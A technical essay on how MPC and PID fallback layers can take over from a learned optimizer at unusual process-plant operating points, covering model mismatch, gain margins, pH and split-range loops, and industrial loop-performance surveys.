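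To hold the plant at 7, the fallback needs a set-point of 7 and a steady correction of $-0.7$, which leaves only 0.3 for lowering the temperature. With disturbances, the edge of the region is still at 9, but it is now 2 units away instead of 9. The theory allows engineers to calculate a new ellipsoid around the optimizer's point, but they would need a model that is accurate there. If the optimizer changes its target every few minutes, they would need many such ellipsoids.

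A return guarantee can still make holding safer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that any unverified controller may run as long as the system stays inside the ellipsoid. The crew could therefore leave the plant at 7 under an ordinary PID loop with the optimizer's last set-point while the decision module monitors $V$. The verified fallback would start the return only if the state approached the ellipsoid's edge. Holding then needs no proof of its own, but engineers must have verified a fallback for the return.

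### A region for each fallback

Having several fallbacks can enlarge or shrink the permitted region. In the reactor example, a state needed to be inside only one of two regions, because the supervisor could choose a bounded controller whose region contained it. Wang and colleagues also use several robust fallbacks to enlarge the permitted region. Both schemes require every fallback to be available.

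A step-down from an optimizer to MPC and then to PID is different because the MPC may fail too. Suppose that MPC can recover the one-variable plant from any deviation below 9. The PID loop can use only 60% of the valve's range, so with negligible disturbances on that shift, it can recover the plant only from deviations below 6. The optimizer fails when the deviation is 8, and MPC takes over. MPC needs about eight minutes to bring the deviation below 6, and if it fails during that time, the PID loop cannot recover the plant. If MPC instead holds the deviation at 8 all night, the PID loop could not recover the plant from an MPC failure at any time that night.

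The optimizer's permitted range then depends on which layers can fail together. If MPC runs on separate hardware and a double failure within eight minutes is very unlikely, the optimizer can use most of MPC's region. If the optimizer and MPC share a server or thermometer, a single fault can disable both, so the optimizer has to stay below 6. Google narrowed its AI's operating range for a similar reason but did not publish a calculated region.

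Few plants could calculate these regions today, because they would need a model tested at the optimizer's operating point, the actual tuning of each fallback, and the remaining range of each valve.

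## Whether a linear MPC model holds at an unusual operating point

If a plant has a linear MPC, it is normally the first layer to take over from a learned optimizer. The MPC calculates its moves using a model that engineers usually fitted near the base case, so the model will be at least slightly wrong at the optimizer's operating point. MPC easily tolerates some model errors, even large ones, but others of only a few percent can make it push the plant in the wrong direction.

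### How engineers make the model

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the usual test procedure, based on information from vendors. Engineers test the running plant day and night for up to 5 to 15 days. They step each input 8 to 15 times, usually one or a few inputs at a time, with steps large enough that the response is at least six times the noise. The steps must also be small enough that the plant still makes a saleable product, so most tests stay near normal operation.

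A fitting program turns the records into step responses. Each is a list of typically 30 to 120 numbers that shows how far one measurement has moved at successive intervals after a unit step in one input. The MPC predicts the plant's behavior by adding up the responses to all its past moves.

For the heated tank at the base case, one extra kilowatt warms the water by 0.15 degrees after 10 minutes and by 0.24 degrees eventually. At half flow, the rise is 0.19 degrees after 10 minutes and 0.48 degrees eventually. The responses are almost identical in the first minute because the same heat goes into the same amount of water. At half flow, a base-case model therefore predicts the next few minutes nearly correctly but only half the final temperature rise.

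The model also includes the effects of the PID loops underneath, because the test records how the plant responds with those loops running. Qin and Badgwell note that a significant change in the loops' tuning may require a new model. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou warn in *MPC* that when a valve reaches its limit, the model becomes wrong for every measurement that depends on that valve's loop. The steam valve described earlier is nearly closed, so it is close to its limit.

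Qin and Badgwell write that a model fitted purely to test data generally cannot predict behaviour outside the range of the test. Mark Darby told McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control* that engineers should test at more than the nominal operating point.

### The correction at each cycle

Most industrial MPC corrects its model in a very simple way. At every cycle it compares the measurement $y_k$ with the model's prediction $\hat y_k$ and adds the difference to all its future predictions:

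$$b_k = y_k - \hat y_k$$

Suppose the tank loses 5 kW through its walls and the model omits this loss. The model predicts 50°C, the thermometer reads 48.8°C, and the correction is −1.2 degrees. The MPC then adds 5 kW, and the water returns to 50°C even though the model still omits the heat loss. The same correction removes a steady offset from any other constant cause, which is why MPC can hold a stable plant at its setpoint with a mediocre model.

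The method assumes that the difference stays constant whatever the MPC does next, but an error in the gain makes it change with every move. Qin and Badgwell add that the correction responds sluggishly to disturbances that enter with the inputs, such as a drop in steam pressure, and that it fails for integrating and unstable processes unless vendors modify it. The tank with the reaction is an even harder case for a model made of step responses. It is unstable at half flow, so its temperature never levels off after a step, and no finite list of numbers can describe the response.

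If the plant settles completely between cycles, a wrong gain has the effect already described for feedback with an assumed gain. Let the true plant be $y = Gu + d$, where $d$ is an unknown constant, and let the model have the gain $G_m$. To remove an error $e_k$, the MPC chooses $\Delta u = e_k/G_m$. The plant actually moves by $G\Delta u$, which leaves

$$e_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{G}{G_m}\right)e_k$$

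The unknown $d$ cancels, so the offset does not affect whether the error shrinks. The error again shrinks only if $G/G_m$ is between 0 and 2.

Engineers widen this range with the penalty on moves. The MPC then minimises

$$(e_k - G_m\Delta u)^2 + R\,\Delta u^2$$

which gives $\Delta u = G_m e_k/(G_m^2 + R)$. This is the full correction multiplied by $G_m^2/(G_m^2+R)$, and the error now shrinks if

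$$0 < \frac{G}{G_m} < 2\left(1 + \frac{R}{G_m^2}\right)$$

| Penalty $R/G_m^2$ | Share of the full correction | Permitted $G/G_m$ | Cycles to remove 90% of an error with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 0 to 20 | 22 |

With the heaviest penalty in the table, the controller can tolerate almost any true gain above the model's. But if the optimizer has doubled the tank's flow, the true gain is half the model's, and the same penalty lengthens the recovery from 22 cycles to 45. No penalty changes the lower limit of zero, so the controller still fails if the gain has the wrong sign.

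Finding a good penalty also takes trial and error. In *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example with one input and one output. They had to change the penalty tenfold to get each distinct kind of response, and after discarding the two most aggressive settings, they still had a range from 10 to 1,000 to choose from.

A wrong dead time makes the range narrower. Suppose that each move shows up one cycle later than the model predicts. Without a penalty, the error then follows

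$$e_{k+1} = e_k - \frac{G}{G_m}\,e_{k-1}$$

which dies away only if $G/G_m$ is between 0 and 1. Even a perfect gain leaves the measurement swinging forever, with a period of six cycles. Halving the corrections raises the limit from 1 to 2, and 2 is exactly the gain ratio of the tank at half flow. Half corrections, which would remove the error in one step if the gain alone were wrong, would leave the tank on the edge of instability if its longer dead time also cost a full cycle.

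These limits are only a guide, because a real MPC acts before the plant has settled and its model includes the plant's dynamics. In the tank, the first minutes of the response hardly depend on the flow, so an MPC that acts every minute could work better than the formula predicts. The final gain matters more when calculating where the plant should end up.

### Two inputs that nearly cancel

A plant with several inputs can be far more sensitive. A standard example is a distillation column studied by Skogestad and Morari, with two inputs and two outputs. Reflux $L$ is condensed liquid returned to the top of the column, and boilup $V$ is vapour sent up from the bottom. The outputs are the fractions of the lighter component in the top product, $y_D$, and in the bottom product, $x_B$:

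$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta y_D\\ \Delta x_B\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.878 & -0.864\\ 1.082 & -1.096\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta L\\ \Delta V\end{pmatrix}$$

The column splits its feed equally into a top product with 99% of the lighter component and a bottom product with 1%, and the flows are relative to a feed rate of 1. We can check the gains with a material balance. Any extra light component in one product must be taken from the other, so each column of the matrix must add up to $\pm 0.98/0.5 = \pm 1.96$, and both do.

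Raising reflux alone makes the top product much purer and the bottom product much less pure. Raising reflux and boilup together makes both products purer, but only slightly, because the effects of reflux and boilup nearly cancel, leaving a gain of $0.878 - 0.864 = 0.014$. Raising the top product from 99.0% to 99.1% with reflux alone takes an increase of 0.0011. Improving both products by 0.1 percentage points takes an increase of 0.071 in both reflux and boilup, more than 60 times as much.

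Control engineers measure this sensitivity with the relative gain. It compares the effect of reflux on the top product when boilup is constant with its effect when another controller adjusts boilup to keep the bottom product constant:

$$\Lambda = \frac{g_{11}g_{22}}{g_{11}g_{22} - g_{12}g_{21}} = \frac{-0.9623}{-0.0274} \approx 35$$

If the true first gain is a fraction $\delta$ lower than the model's and the other three are correct, the ratio $G/G_m$ from the simple case becomes $1 - \Lambda\delta$. The ratio reaches zero when $\delta$ is $1/35$, or 2.9%. The matrix is then singular, and reflux and boilup cannot set the two purities independently.

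At a 4% error, the ratio is −0.4. Suppose the MPC raises both flows by 0.071 to make both products purer by 0.1 percentage points. The bottom product improves as planned, but the top product's purity falls by 0.15 points, leaving it 0.25 points below its target. The MPC raises the flows again, and the purity error grows by 40% each cycle. Smaller corrections slow this growth but don't stop it. A 3% error in the other direction takes the ratio just above 2, where a penalty on moves does help.

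The calculation changes only one gain, but the gains of a real column rarely change one at a time. The material balance links them, and raising reflux and boilup together normally still improves the separation at the new point. A reversal is more likely to come from the fitted model, because each of the four gains has an error and the small difference between two large numbers may have the wrong sign from the start. Darby and colleagues recommend using material balances and other known relations between gains during fitting instead of imposing them afterwards.

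In a column this pure, the weak effect is roughly proportional to the impurity in the products, so its size changes with the operating point. If an optimizer saves steam by letting both impurities rise from 1% to 2.5%, raising both flows has about two and a half times the effect that the base-case model predicts. An MPC that makes full corrections would then be unstable, even though every sign in its model is right. Qin and Badgwell report that engineers often give the MPC the logarithm of a column's composition. This removes much of the change in the effect's size, because equal moves produce roughly equal percentage changes in impurity.

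A temperature loop beneath the MPC gives further protection. If a PID loop adjusts boilup to hold a temperature that tracks the bottom product, reflux hardly affects that product. One of the four gains falls to about zero and the relative gain to about 1. Engineers can then measure the small effect of reflux directly in the plant test, without subtracting two large numbers. Darby and colleagues recommend keeping such a loop if it works well. This is also a reason to have a learned optimizer write temperature set-points and leave the boilup valve to the loop.

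Some commercial MPC programs check for weak combinations at every cycle and stop controlling them. Qin and Badgwell describe a simulated catalytic cracker that lost its oxygen analyser, leaving the MPC with two temperatures that respond almost identically. A supervisory program limited control to one of them. Without that program, the input moves became erratic. With one target uncontrolled, however, the plant may drift away from part of the operating point that the MPC was supposed to hold.

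### When the MPC takes over outside its limits

The takeover can fail even when the model is accurate, because engineers also set the MPC's limits for the base case. Suppose the tank's MPC may use flows from 0.8 to 1.2 litres per second and may change the flow by at most 0.05 per minute. The optimizer has left the flow at 0.5. The MPC's first move can raise it only to 0.55, below the lower limit of 0.8, so no plan satisfies both limits and the problem is infeasible. The outcome depends on how the software handles infeasibility. If it suspends the lower limit until the flow gets there, the MPC reaches 0.8 in six minutes. This is an unplanned return towards the base case, and heater power has to rise from 63 to 101 kW to keep the water at 50°C.

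Most MPC products treat limits on measurements as soft, which means the calculation allows a violation but adds a penalty for it. If an MPC with a soft limit of 52°C takes over at 54°C, it can still compute a valid plan, which is to cool the tank. Other products rank the limits and drop the least important until a solution exists. Both methods keep the MPC running, but neither is designed to hold the tank at 54°C.

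The MPC may also switch itself off. According to Qin and Badgwell's survey, the widely used product DMC-plus shut down with a warning if it could not find a steady state for an integrating variable such as a level. It also turned off if its planned moves ended too far from its steady-state targets, or if a critical measurement failed. This describes software from around 2000, although Darby and colleagues also call the shutdown for levels common. An operating point far outside the base-case limits could trigger such a shutdown, leaving the plant on PID within a cycle or two of stepping down from the optimizer to MPC.

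The MPC may move the plant even when the plant is inside all its limits. At every cycle, almost all the products in the survey first calculate the best steady state from the model's final gains, then plan a path to it. Some use a linear program, whose solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. If an extra litre per second is priced in the MPC at €40 an hour and its heat at €13, the linear program raises the flow to 1.2, whatever flow the optimizer chose. There may have been a good reason for the optimizer's half flow, such as a downstream bottleneck, that nobody entered in the MPC.

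Wrong final gains cause the most harm in this calculation. If the MPC has to warm the half-flow tank by 5 degrees to reach a profitable limit, the base-case gain gives a target of 21 extra kilowatts when 10 would be enough. The correction at each cycle reduces the target only as the excess warming appears. With many inputs, a fitted matrix may also contain combinations that appear profitable but do not exist in the plant. According to Darby and colleagues, the steady-state calculation can use these combinations and cause cycling or instability, usually when the strongest inputs are at their limits and the MPC has to use weaker ones. A learned optimizer that runs close to many limits leaves the plant in that position.

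Engineers who want the MPC to hold the plant where it is therefore have to prepare a separate mode. Darby and colleagues mention steady-state calculations that minimise the distance from chosen resting values instead of a cost. At the takeover, the software could set the resting values to the plant's present values, switch off the prices, and replace base-case limits that exist only for convenience, but it has to keep the real safety and equipment limits. The MPC also needs sensible starting estimates, which are part of the transfer itself.

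### What the record of working plants shows

Industry practitioners agree that MPC models go out of date, but they measure the problem poorly. Darby and colleagues write that a changed operating point can invalidate parts of a model, as can modifications to the plant. They estimate that the plant test and model fitting often take more than half of a project's time, and 50% to 70% of the work of starting up the controller also goes into the model.

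Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 33% of MPC users in Japan said that responding to declining performance was a major problem. They attribute the decline to changes in feed rate and quality, worn equipment and new operating strategies. But they write that the difference between a nonlinear process and a linear model often does little harm. Both observations fit the arithmetic above, because a single gain can be wrong by half without making a loop unstable, while a column with a relative gain of 35 has almost no tolerance for error.

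Soesanto (2024), in *Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process*, simulated a large vessel that separates bitumen from oil sands, with parameters fitted to industrial data. The plant runs in several modes because the ore grade changes. Differences between the MPC's model and the simulated plant made the controller fluctuate, so Soesanto had a learned program choose among several MPC models. Dogru (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty*, writes that model errors and operational changes significantly degrade performance when engineers fix the MPC's settings in advance, and uses learning to adjust those settings.

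None of these works reports an MPC that inherited an operating point from a learned optimizer and then had to hold it. The surveys describe controllers that failed gradually, while engineers could still retune them. A takeover gives engineers much less time to do so.

Detecting a bad model beforehand would help, but ordinary operating data can be misleading. *MPC model plant mismatch detection through slow feature analysis* reports that conventional detection methods fail when disturbances are large. Its proposed method removes the fast variations from the data and looks for model errors in the slow ones. This method did better than a conventional one in simulated and industrial cases, and it can show which parts of a model need a new test.

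### Models for more than one operating point

If one linear model cannot cover the plant, engineers can prepare several. In gain scheduling, they divide the plant's operating range into regions by one or more key variables and give each region its own model and tuning. Forbes and colleagues describe paper machines that make many grades. Engineers group the grades by weight, test one representative grade in each group, and load the matching model when production changes.

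Scheduling depends on choosing the right key variable. Scheduling the tank's models by flow would work well, but scheduling them by temperature would be useless because the water is at 50°C at both operating points. On the bitumen vessel, ore grade was the natural choice, but Soesanto found that the operating mode also depended on other conditions, such as tailings density. A learned optimizer may combine conditions in ways that don't show up in any single variable.

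Engineers can sometimes derive the schedule from physics without more tests. Qin and Badgwell describe an early MPC that controlled a power-station steam generator in the 1970s. The generator responded more slowly at low load, so the developers changed the interval between control cycles to match. The same method works for the tank. If the MPC acts every two minutes at half flow instead of every minute, the time constant is still 10 cycles and the dead time is still half a cycle, so the only change the model needs is a doubled gain.

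Darby and colleagues say that switching among fitted models would be easy but is uncommon. Ethylene furnaces are an exception, with a model for each main type of feed. Paper grades and furnace feeds recur, so testing each one is worthwhile. When an optimizer keeps finding new operating points, engineers have no fixed list of points to test, and a bank of models covers only the points that someone has tested or calculated.

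Nonlinear MPC replaces the bank of models with one model meant for the whole range. A model built on mass and energy balances can predict over a much wider range than one fitted to test data, but it costs more to develop. In a 1999 survey, Qin and Badgwell counted 93 nonlinear applications among more than 4,600, and Darby and Nikolaou (2012) still called linear MPC the technology of choice for the process industry. Neural network models, like fitted linear ones, are unreliable outside the data they were fitted to. One product in the 1999 survey calculated a confidence index and gradually switched off its neural network when the index was low, so at an operating point its training data did not cover, it would have become linear MPC.

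The simulator on which the optimizer trained is often another source of models. Engineers can make small changes to its inputs at the optimizer's operating point and calculate a linear model there in minutes. Darby and colleagues think a linear model taken from a fitted physical one may well be adequate for MPC. But both layers would then depend on the same simulator, so if the optimizer has driven the plant to a point where the simulator is wrong, the new MPC model will be wrong there too.

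### Learning the model from the optimizer's own data

The optimizer's operating records cover the conditions where the MPC lacks a model, but they can be worse than useless for fitting one because the optimizer was reacting to the plant the whole time. If it adds 2 kW to the half-flow tank for every degree that the water is too cold, every record shows more heat together with colder water. A program that fits temperature to heater power then finds a gain of −0.5 degrees per kilowatt, while the true gain is +0.48. Because the fitted gain describes the optimizer's rule, an MPC that used it would heat the tank when it should cool it.

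Deliberate nudges solve this problem. If the optimizer adds a small random amount $r$ to its chosen heater power and records it, engineers can calculate the gain from the part of the data that $r$ caused:

$$G = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,r)}{\operatorname{cov}(u,r)}$$

Disturbances do not correlate with $r$, so they average out with enough data. A simple fit of $y$ to $u$ is still biased unless the nudges are much larger than the optimizer's reactions. With disturbances of 1 degree, the fit gives 0.28 for nudges of 4 kW and 0.47 for nudges of 20 kW. Darby and colleagues describe the same approach for plant tests with the controller running, in which engineers add random two-level signals and try to make them large enough to overwhelm the feedback.

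Closed-loop data can therefore be sufficient, but months of smooth operation under the optimizer may contain almost no usable information. The inputs have to move, and in the right combinations. For the distillation column, small independent changes to reflux and boilup mainly reveal the strong effect, while the weak one is hard to distinguish from noise. To measure the weak effect, engineers have to move both flows together by a large amount. If an optimizer always moves two inputs in the same proportion, however, no calculation can separate their effects.

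The optimizer must also hold the plant at one operating point long enough to complete the step tests. Darby and colleagues suggest steps that last on average a third of the plant's settling time. The tank at half flow takes about 80 minutes to settle, so 15 steps of the heater would take nearly seven hours. Chemical Processing's *Project Aims to Bolster Model-Based Control* describes a research project that automated such experiments and minimized their economic cost. For a learned optimizer, that cost would include the profit lost while it holds the plant at one point.

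Before relying on the MPC, engineers can run its model alongside the optimizer and compare its predictions with the measurements, as they do before they first switch an MPC on. The comparison is informative only during the nudges, because a model with half the correct gain can still perfectly predict a tank at steady state.

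## Whether PID loops can hold a point they were not tuned for

If the MPC shuts itself off, or the plant never had one, the PID loops take over. They need no model of the optimizer's operating point, because the integral term automatically moves the valve to its new position. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says integral action gives the correct steady state "even for nonlinear processes", as long as a steady state exists.

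Mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee a loop will hold a point it was not tuned for. *Stability of the integral control of stable nonlinear* (2016) treats plants that settle by themselves at any fixed input and whose settled output always rises with the input. For these plants, it rigorously supports engineers' belief that a PI controller with a small enough gain always works. *Integral Control of Linear Systems with Actuator Nonlinearities*, by Logemann, Ryan and Townley, gives a similar guarantee for a linear plant with a nonlinear valve when the process gain is positive, the integral gain is small enough and the valve can reach the target.

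The plant does not have to be near its base case to meet these conditions, so a PID loop can hold many operating points it was not tuned for. However, an optimizer can also choose a point that does not meet one of them.

### How far the process gain can rise or fall

How small the controller gain must be depends mainly on the dead time. Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, describe a process by its gain $k$, time constant $\tau_1$ and dead time $\theta$. The engineer chooses $\tau_c$, the time constant that the controlled loop should have, and the SIMC rule gives the PI settings:

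$$K_c = \frac{1}{k}\,\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_c+\theta}, \qquad \tau_I = \min\{\tau_1,\ 4(\tau_c+\theta)\}$$

For tight control they recommend $\tau_c = \theta$. If the integral time equals the process time constant, the controller cancels the lag of the process. A signal that goes once around the loop is then multiplied by

$$L(s) = K_c\,\frac{\tau_1 s+1}{\tau_1 s}\cdot\frac{k\,e^{-\theta s}}{\tau_1 s+1} = \frac{e^{-\theta s}}{2\theta s}$$

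To test stability, engineers set $s = i\omega$, which describes a sine wave of frequency $\omega$. The factor $1/s$ delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle, and the dead time delays it by a further angle $\theta\omega$. At $\theta\omega = \pi/2$ the total delay is half a cycle, so each correction adds to the error. At that frequency the wave comes back at $1/(2\theta\omega) = 1/\pi$ of its original size and dies out. The gain margin is $\pi \approx 3.14$, the factor by which the process gain would have to grow before the wave stopped dying out.

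If the process gain at the optimizer's point is four times the value used for tuning, and the time constant and dead time are the same, the wave comes back 1.27 times larger and the oscillation grows. If the gain is a quarter of the tuning value, the loop stays stable, but $\tau_c+\theta$ rises from $2\theta$ to $8\theta$, so the loop responds about four times more slowly.

A gain margin of 3.14 is generous, since Skogestad and Grimholt give 1.7 as a typical minimum. The dead time could also grow to 3.14 times its original value before the loop became unstable. For very slow processes, the rule shortens the integral time and the gain margin falls slightly, but no lower than 2.96.

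The heated tank is one of these slow processes. At the base case, the rule gives its heater loop 42 kW per degree and an integral time of 4 minutes. Skogestad and Grimholt note that only the ratio $k/\tau_1$ matters for tuning such a process, and halving the flow leaves that ratio unchanged. But halving the flow also doubles the dead time, which cuts the gain margin from 3.0 to 1.4. The loop still holds the tank at 50°C but oscillates longer after a disturbance. It would become unstable below about 38% of the base-case flow.

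A stable loop can still be too weak to keep the plant within its limits. Skogestad and Grimholt give a lower bound on the controller gain:

$$|K_c| > \frac{|\Delta u_0|}{|\Delta y_{max}|}$$

Here $\Delta u_0$ is the change in input that cancels the expected disturbance, and $\Delta y_{max}$ is the largest deviation the plant can accept. If the incoming water turns 5 degrees colder at half flow, the heater must supply another 10.5 kW. If the tank may cool by 2 degrees, the loop needs a gain of at least 5.3 kW per degree. If the optimizer runs the tank half a degree above its lowest permitted temperature, the loop needs at least 21 kW per degree. A loop with a lower gain could be stable there and still let the tank fall below the limit when the incoming water turns colder.

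### Acid, cooling water and large changes in gain

The gain of some processes changes far more than the tank's. In pH neutralization, a controller typically adds a base to an acidic stream. The pH scale is logarithmic, so the effect of a small dose depends strongly on the present pH. For a strong acid and a strong base in water, the process gain is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{10^{-pH} + 10^{\,pH-14}}$$

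The same dose moves the pH 50 times less at pH 5 than at pH 7, and 500 times less at pH 4. Moving the set-point from 5.0 to 5.5 multiplies the gain by 3.16, slightly more than the SIMC gain margin, so the loop would probably oscillate without settling. If an optimizer lowers the set-point from 7 to 6 to save base, the gain falls to a fifth and the loop becomes slow. Weak acids in the stream act as buffers and reduce these changes in gain, but their concentration can vary from day to day.

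A heat exchanger has less gain when the flow of cooling water is high. Suppose a process stream enters at 90°C and the water enters at 20°C from the opposite end. The stream gives up 10 kW for each degree it cools, and the exchanger transfers 20 kW per degree of temperature difference. When the water flow has the same heat capacity as the stream, 10% more water cools the stream's outlet by 1.4 degrees. At four times that water flow, the same extra amount of water cools it by only 0.08 degrees, about one-eighteenth as much. These figures assume that the heat-transfer coefficient does not change with flow. If an optimizer has been using plenty of cheap water to save something more expensive, the PID loop that takes over can hold the outlet temperature but will take much longer to correct an error than at the lower flow.

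### At the top of a yield curve

Reducing the controller gain does not help if the process gain changes sign, as it does in the catalytic cracker and in Bloor and colleagues' reactor. Suppose another reactor's yield peaks at 90% at 80°C and is $90 - 0.1\,(T-80)^2$ percent at other temperatures. A loop that adjusts temperature to control yield can hold 89.6% at 78°C. If a poorer feed then lowers the whole curve by half a point, the peak falls to 89.5% and no temperature gives the target yield. The loop keeps heating, passes the peak, and heats further as the yield drops, until something stops it. An optimizer that maximises yield will bring the reactor close to this peak. The safer fallback is a loop that holds the temperature at its last value, because adding heat normally raises the temperature on either side of the peak.

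### A valve with no room left

A loop also fails when holding the target takes more than its actuator can supply. Suppose the optimizer raises the tank's flow to 1.15 litres per second, and the heater can supply at most 150 kW. Holding 50°C takes 145 kW, so the heater can make up for incoming water that is only one degree colder. If the water is 5 degrees colder, the tank settles at about 46°C. The control room display still shows the loop in automatic mode, but the loop can't add any more heat. Its integral term also keeps growing, which causes problems when another controller or an operator takes over.

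Retuning a PID loop does not help if the valve cannot cancel a disturbance at steady state. Skogestad and Grimholt point out that no controller can control such a process. The crew would have to lower the flow or accept colder water.

### Two loops that disturb each other

Engineers pair each measurement with one valve or pump, and a change of operating point can make a good pairing bad. Suppose two pumps blend liquids A and B. The loop on pump A holds the total flow, and the loop on pump B holds the share of A. In the base case, A makes up 80% of the blend. If an operator raises the total flow by 10%, pump A delivers the increase, and the share of A rises from 80% to 82% until pump B catches up. If the optimizer has changed the recipe to 20% A, the same increase raises the share from 20% to 27%.

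The relative gain, described earlier for the distillation column, measures this. For this pairing it equals the share of A, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If the composition loop is faster, the effect of pump A on the total flow rises from $1/0.8 = 1.25$ to $1/0.2 = 5$, a fourfold increase, which is enough to make a SIMC-tuned flow loop unstable. Flow loops are usually faster than composition loops, so the more likely result is that the blend goes off specification after every change in flow. Swapping the pumps between the loops solves the problem, but engineers have to program and test the swap beforehand.

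### The minimum gain at an unstable point

The theorems on integral action assume that the plant would settle by itself. At an open-loop unstable point it does not, and too little gain becomes the main danger. For the simplest unstable process, with a proportional controller and no dead time,

$$\tau\frac{dy}{dt} = y + k\,u, \quad u = -K_c\,y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{1-kK_c}{\tau}\,y$$

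The deviation shrinks only if $kK_c > 1$. Adding an integral term does not lower this minimum.

The tank with the reaction satisfies the condition easily. At half flow, the reaction adds 0.9 kW more per degree of warming than the water removes, so the heater loop must take away more than 0.9 kW per degree, and with the SIMC setting it takes away 42. Dead time also sets a maximum, about 65 kW per degree for a purely proportional controller, so the range of workable settings is wide.

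Other reactors leave less margin. In a standard textbook reactor used by Seborg, Edgar and Mellichamp, an exothermic reaction runs in 100 litres of liquid at 350 K. The liquid stays for one minute on average, and half the reactant is converted. Without control, a temperature deviation at this point doubles about every 15 seconds. According to their equations, linearised at this point, a proportional controller has to cool the jacket by at least 1.14 degrees for each degree of warming in the reactor. A loop that cools it by 2 degrees per degree of warming at the base case would cool it by only 1 degree if the coolant valve were nearly open at the optimizer's point and each valve movement had half its usual effect, which is too little to hold the reactor.

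A PID loop at an operating point it was not tuned for can fail with slow, growing swings that look much like those caused by too much gain. Operators naturally respond to swings by lowering the controller gain, which can make the swings worse if the operating point is unstable.

### How well industrial loops perform

All these calculations assume a working loop with sensible settings, which many plants do not have. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, by Desborough and Miller, rated 26,000 PID controllers from many industries for Honeywell around 2000. It found 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The remaining 36% ran in open loop, meaning that the controller was in manual or its output was at a limit for more than 30% of the record. Some of these were meant to run in open loop, such as a bypass controller used only during startup. Desborough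 and Miller also estimated that up to 30% of MPC controllers were inoperative, and that operators had effectively disabled a similar share by tightening the limits.

They describe a typical case in which a loop suits one way of running the plant but not another. A night operator changes a controller's gain to suit maximum throughput. The day operator, unaware of the change, tries to save energy, gets repeated alarms from the loop and puts it in manual. The plant loses some energy efficiency, and the operator has to adjust the valve for the rest of the shift.

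Later figures vary a lot. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) cites Starr's 2015 estimate that 30% of loops run in manual, 15% have an output out of range, 30% increase variability and only 25% improve the process. Nash (2020), the president of the monitoring company Control Station, reported that across 116 plants only 14% of loops spent most of the time outside their normal mode and 20% needed tuning. These plants had bought software to monitor their loops, so they may do better than average.

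*Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* (Rice, 2026), a newer article from the same company, is less encouraging. It covers nearly 200 plants and reports that loops which staff assumed were good were often saturated, in the wrong mode or off target. Control Station's *Overall Controller Effectiveness (OCE) Calculator* shows 73.9% of operation in normal mode, 68.2% without saturation and 65.8% with an acceptable error. Multiplying these gives a score of 33%, though the company does not say whether the three percentages are averages.

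Nash also reports that operators tend to switch loops to manual when a critical loop runs near a constraint, and when the production rate changes a lot but nobody adjusts the controller. A learned optimizer can cause both at once. A Siemens brochure cites unnamed studies in which a quarter of loops still used their settings from when the plant first started up. If that is right, those settings may be out of date even for the base case.

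These surveys combine results from all operating conditions. According to Processing Magazine's *State-based analytics empower plant-wide optimization*, traditional monitoring software could not assess a loop separately for each operating phase, strategy or product. A loop with a good average score could therefore perform poorly at the operating point the optimizer uses at night.

### Schedules, overrides and split ranges

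Engineers can extend the range of a PID loop with standard functions. *Towards Standardising PID Controllers in the Process Industry* (Bauer, Sundström and colleagues, 2026) reports that NAMUR, an association of automation users in Germany, lists gain scheduling, split range and valve linearization among the basic functions of a PID controller. Many plants may therefore already have the software but lack the settings for an unusual operating point.

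Gain scheduling for a PID loop uses a table of controller settings instead of a bank of models. If the tank's table is based on flow, the controller gain should be proportional to flow and the integral time inversely proportional to it. At half flow, this gives a gain of 21 kW per degree and an integral time of 8 minutes, which restores the gain margin to 3.0. Suppose engineers tested only flows between 0.8 and 1.2 litres per second, and the table uses its 0.8 entry for anything lower. The gain margin at half flow is then 1.8, compared with 1.4 with fixed settings.

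The choice of measurement matters as much here as it does for MPC models. A pH schedule needs a measure of how strongly the stream is buffered as well as its pH. In the reactor example, the schedule could not be based on yield near the peak, because yield is 89.6% at both 78°C and 82°C but the gain has opposite signs at those two temperatures. A schedule based on temperature would work as long as the peak stayed at 80°C.

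Adaptive PID controllers avoid the table by adjusting their own settings as they run. In *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, Hägglund (2026) recalls that an early industrial product of this kind went wrong because it was hard to initialise, nobody could correct its tuning by hand, and it should have adapted only when something was disturbing the process. Adaptive controllers and reinforcement learning tuners that learn online can therefore learn little from a plant that an optimizer keeps very steady.

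Override control lets several controllers share one valve. A selector compares their outputs and passes one on, such as the lowest demand for fuel. A temperature loop normally sets the fuel valve, and a pressure loop takes over when the pressure gets too high. Engineers have to know which limits the plant could reach at the optimizer's point, measure each of them and tune a controller for it. If the optimizer runs next to a limit that was never important before, there may be no override for it. An old override can also move the plant away from the optimizer's point. If the tank's flow is 0.5 litres per second, a minimum-flow override set at 0.8 would take over the feed valve and start raising the flow as soon as the optimizer stopped.

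A split-range controller uses one output to move two valves. Between 50% and 100% it might open a steam valve that can supply 150 kW, and between 50% and 0% a cooling valve that can remove 50 kW. Each 1% of output then changes heating by 3 kW but cooling by only 1 kW. A loop tuned for heating therefore has a third of its intended gain when the optimizer's point needs cooling. In an exothermic reactor, which needs heat to start and cooling afterwards, this drop can put the loop below its minimum gain. A loop tuned for cooling has three times its intended gain when it heats, which uses up nearly all of the SIMC gain margin. Engineers can correct the difference in the split-range block if they know what each valve delivers at the temperatures and pressures the optimizer has chosen.

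### What engineers can test beforehand

If the optimizer writes set-points, the PID loops are already running at the unusual operating point. The easiest test is to freeze the set-points for a few quiet hours, with the optimizer on standby, and watch whether the loops hold the plant there. Control Global's *New process metric points way through a haze of KPIs* (2025) suggests checking whether each loop stays in its normal mode, keeps its output within range, and keeps the measurement near the set-point. If the optimizer moves the valves itself, the same test requires switching on an idle PID loop, which is already a small step-down.

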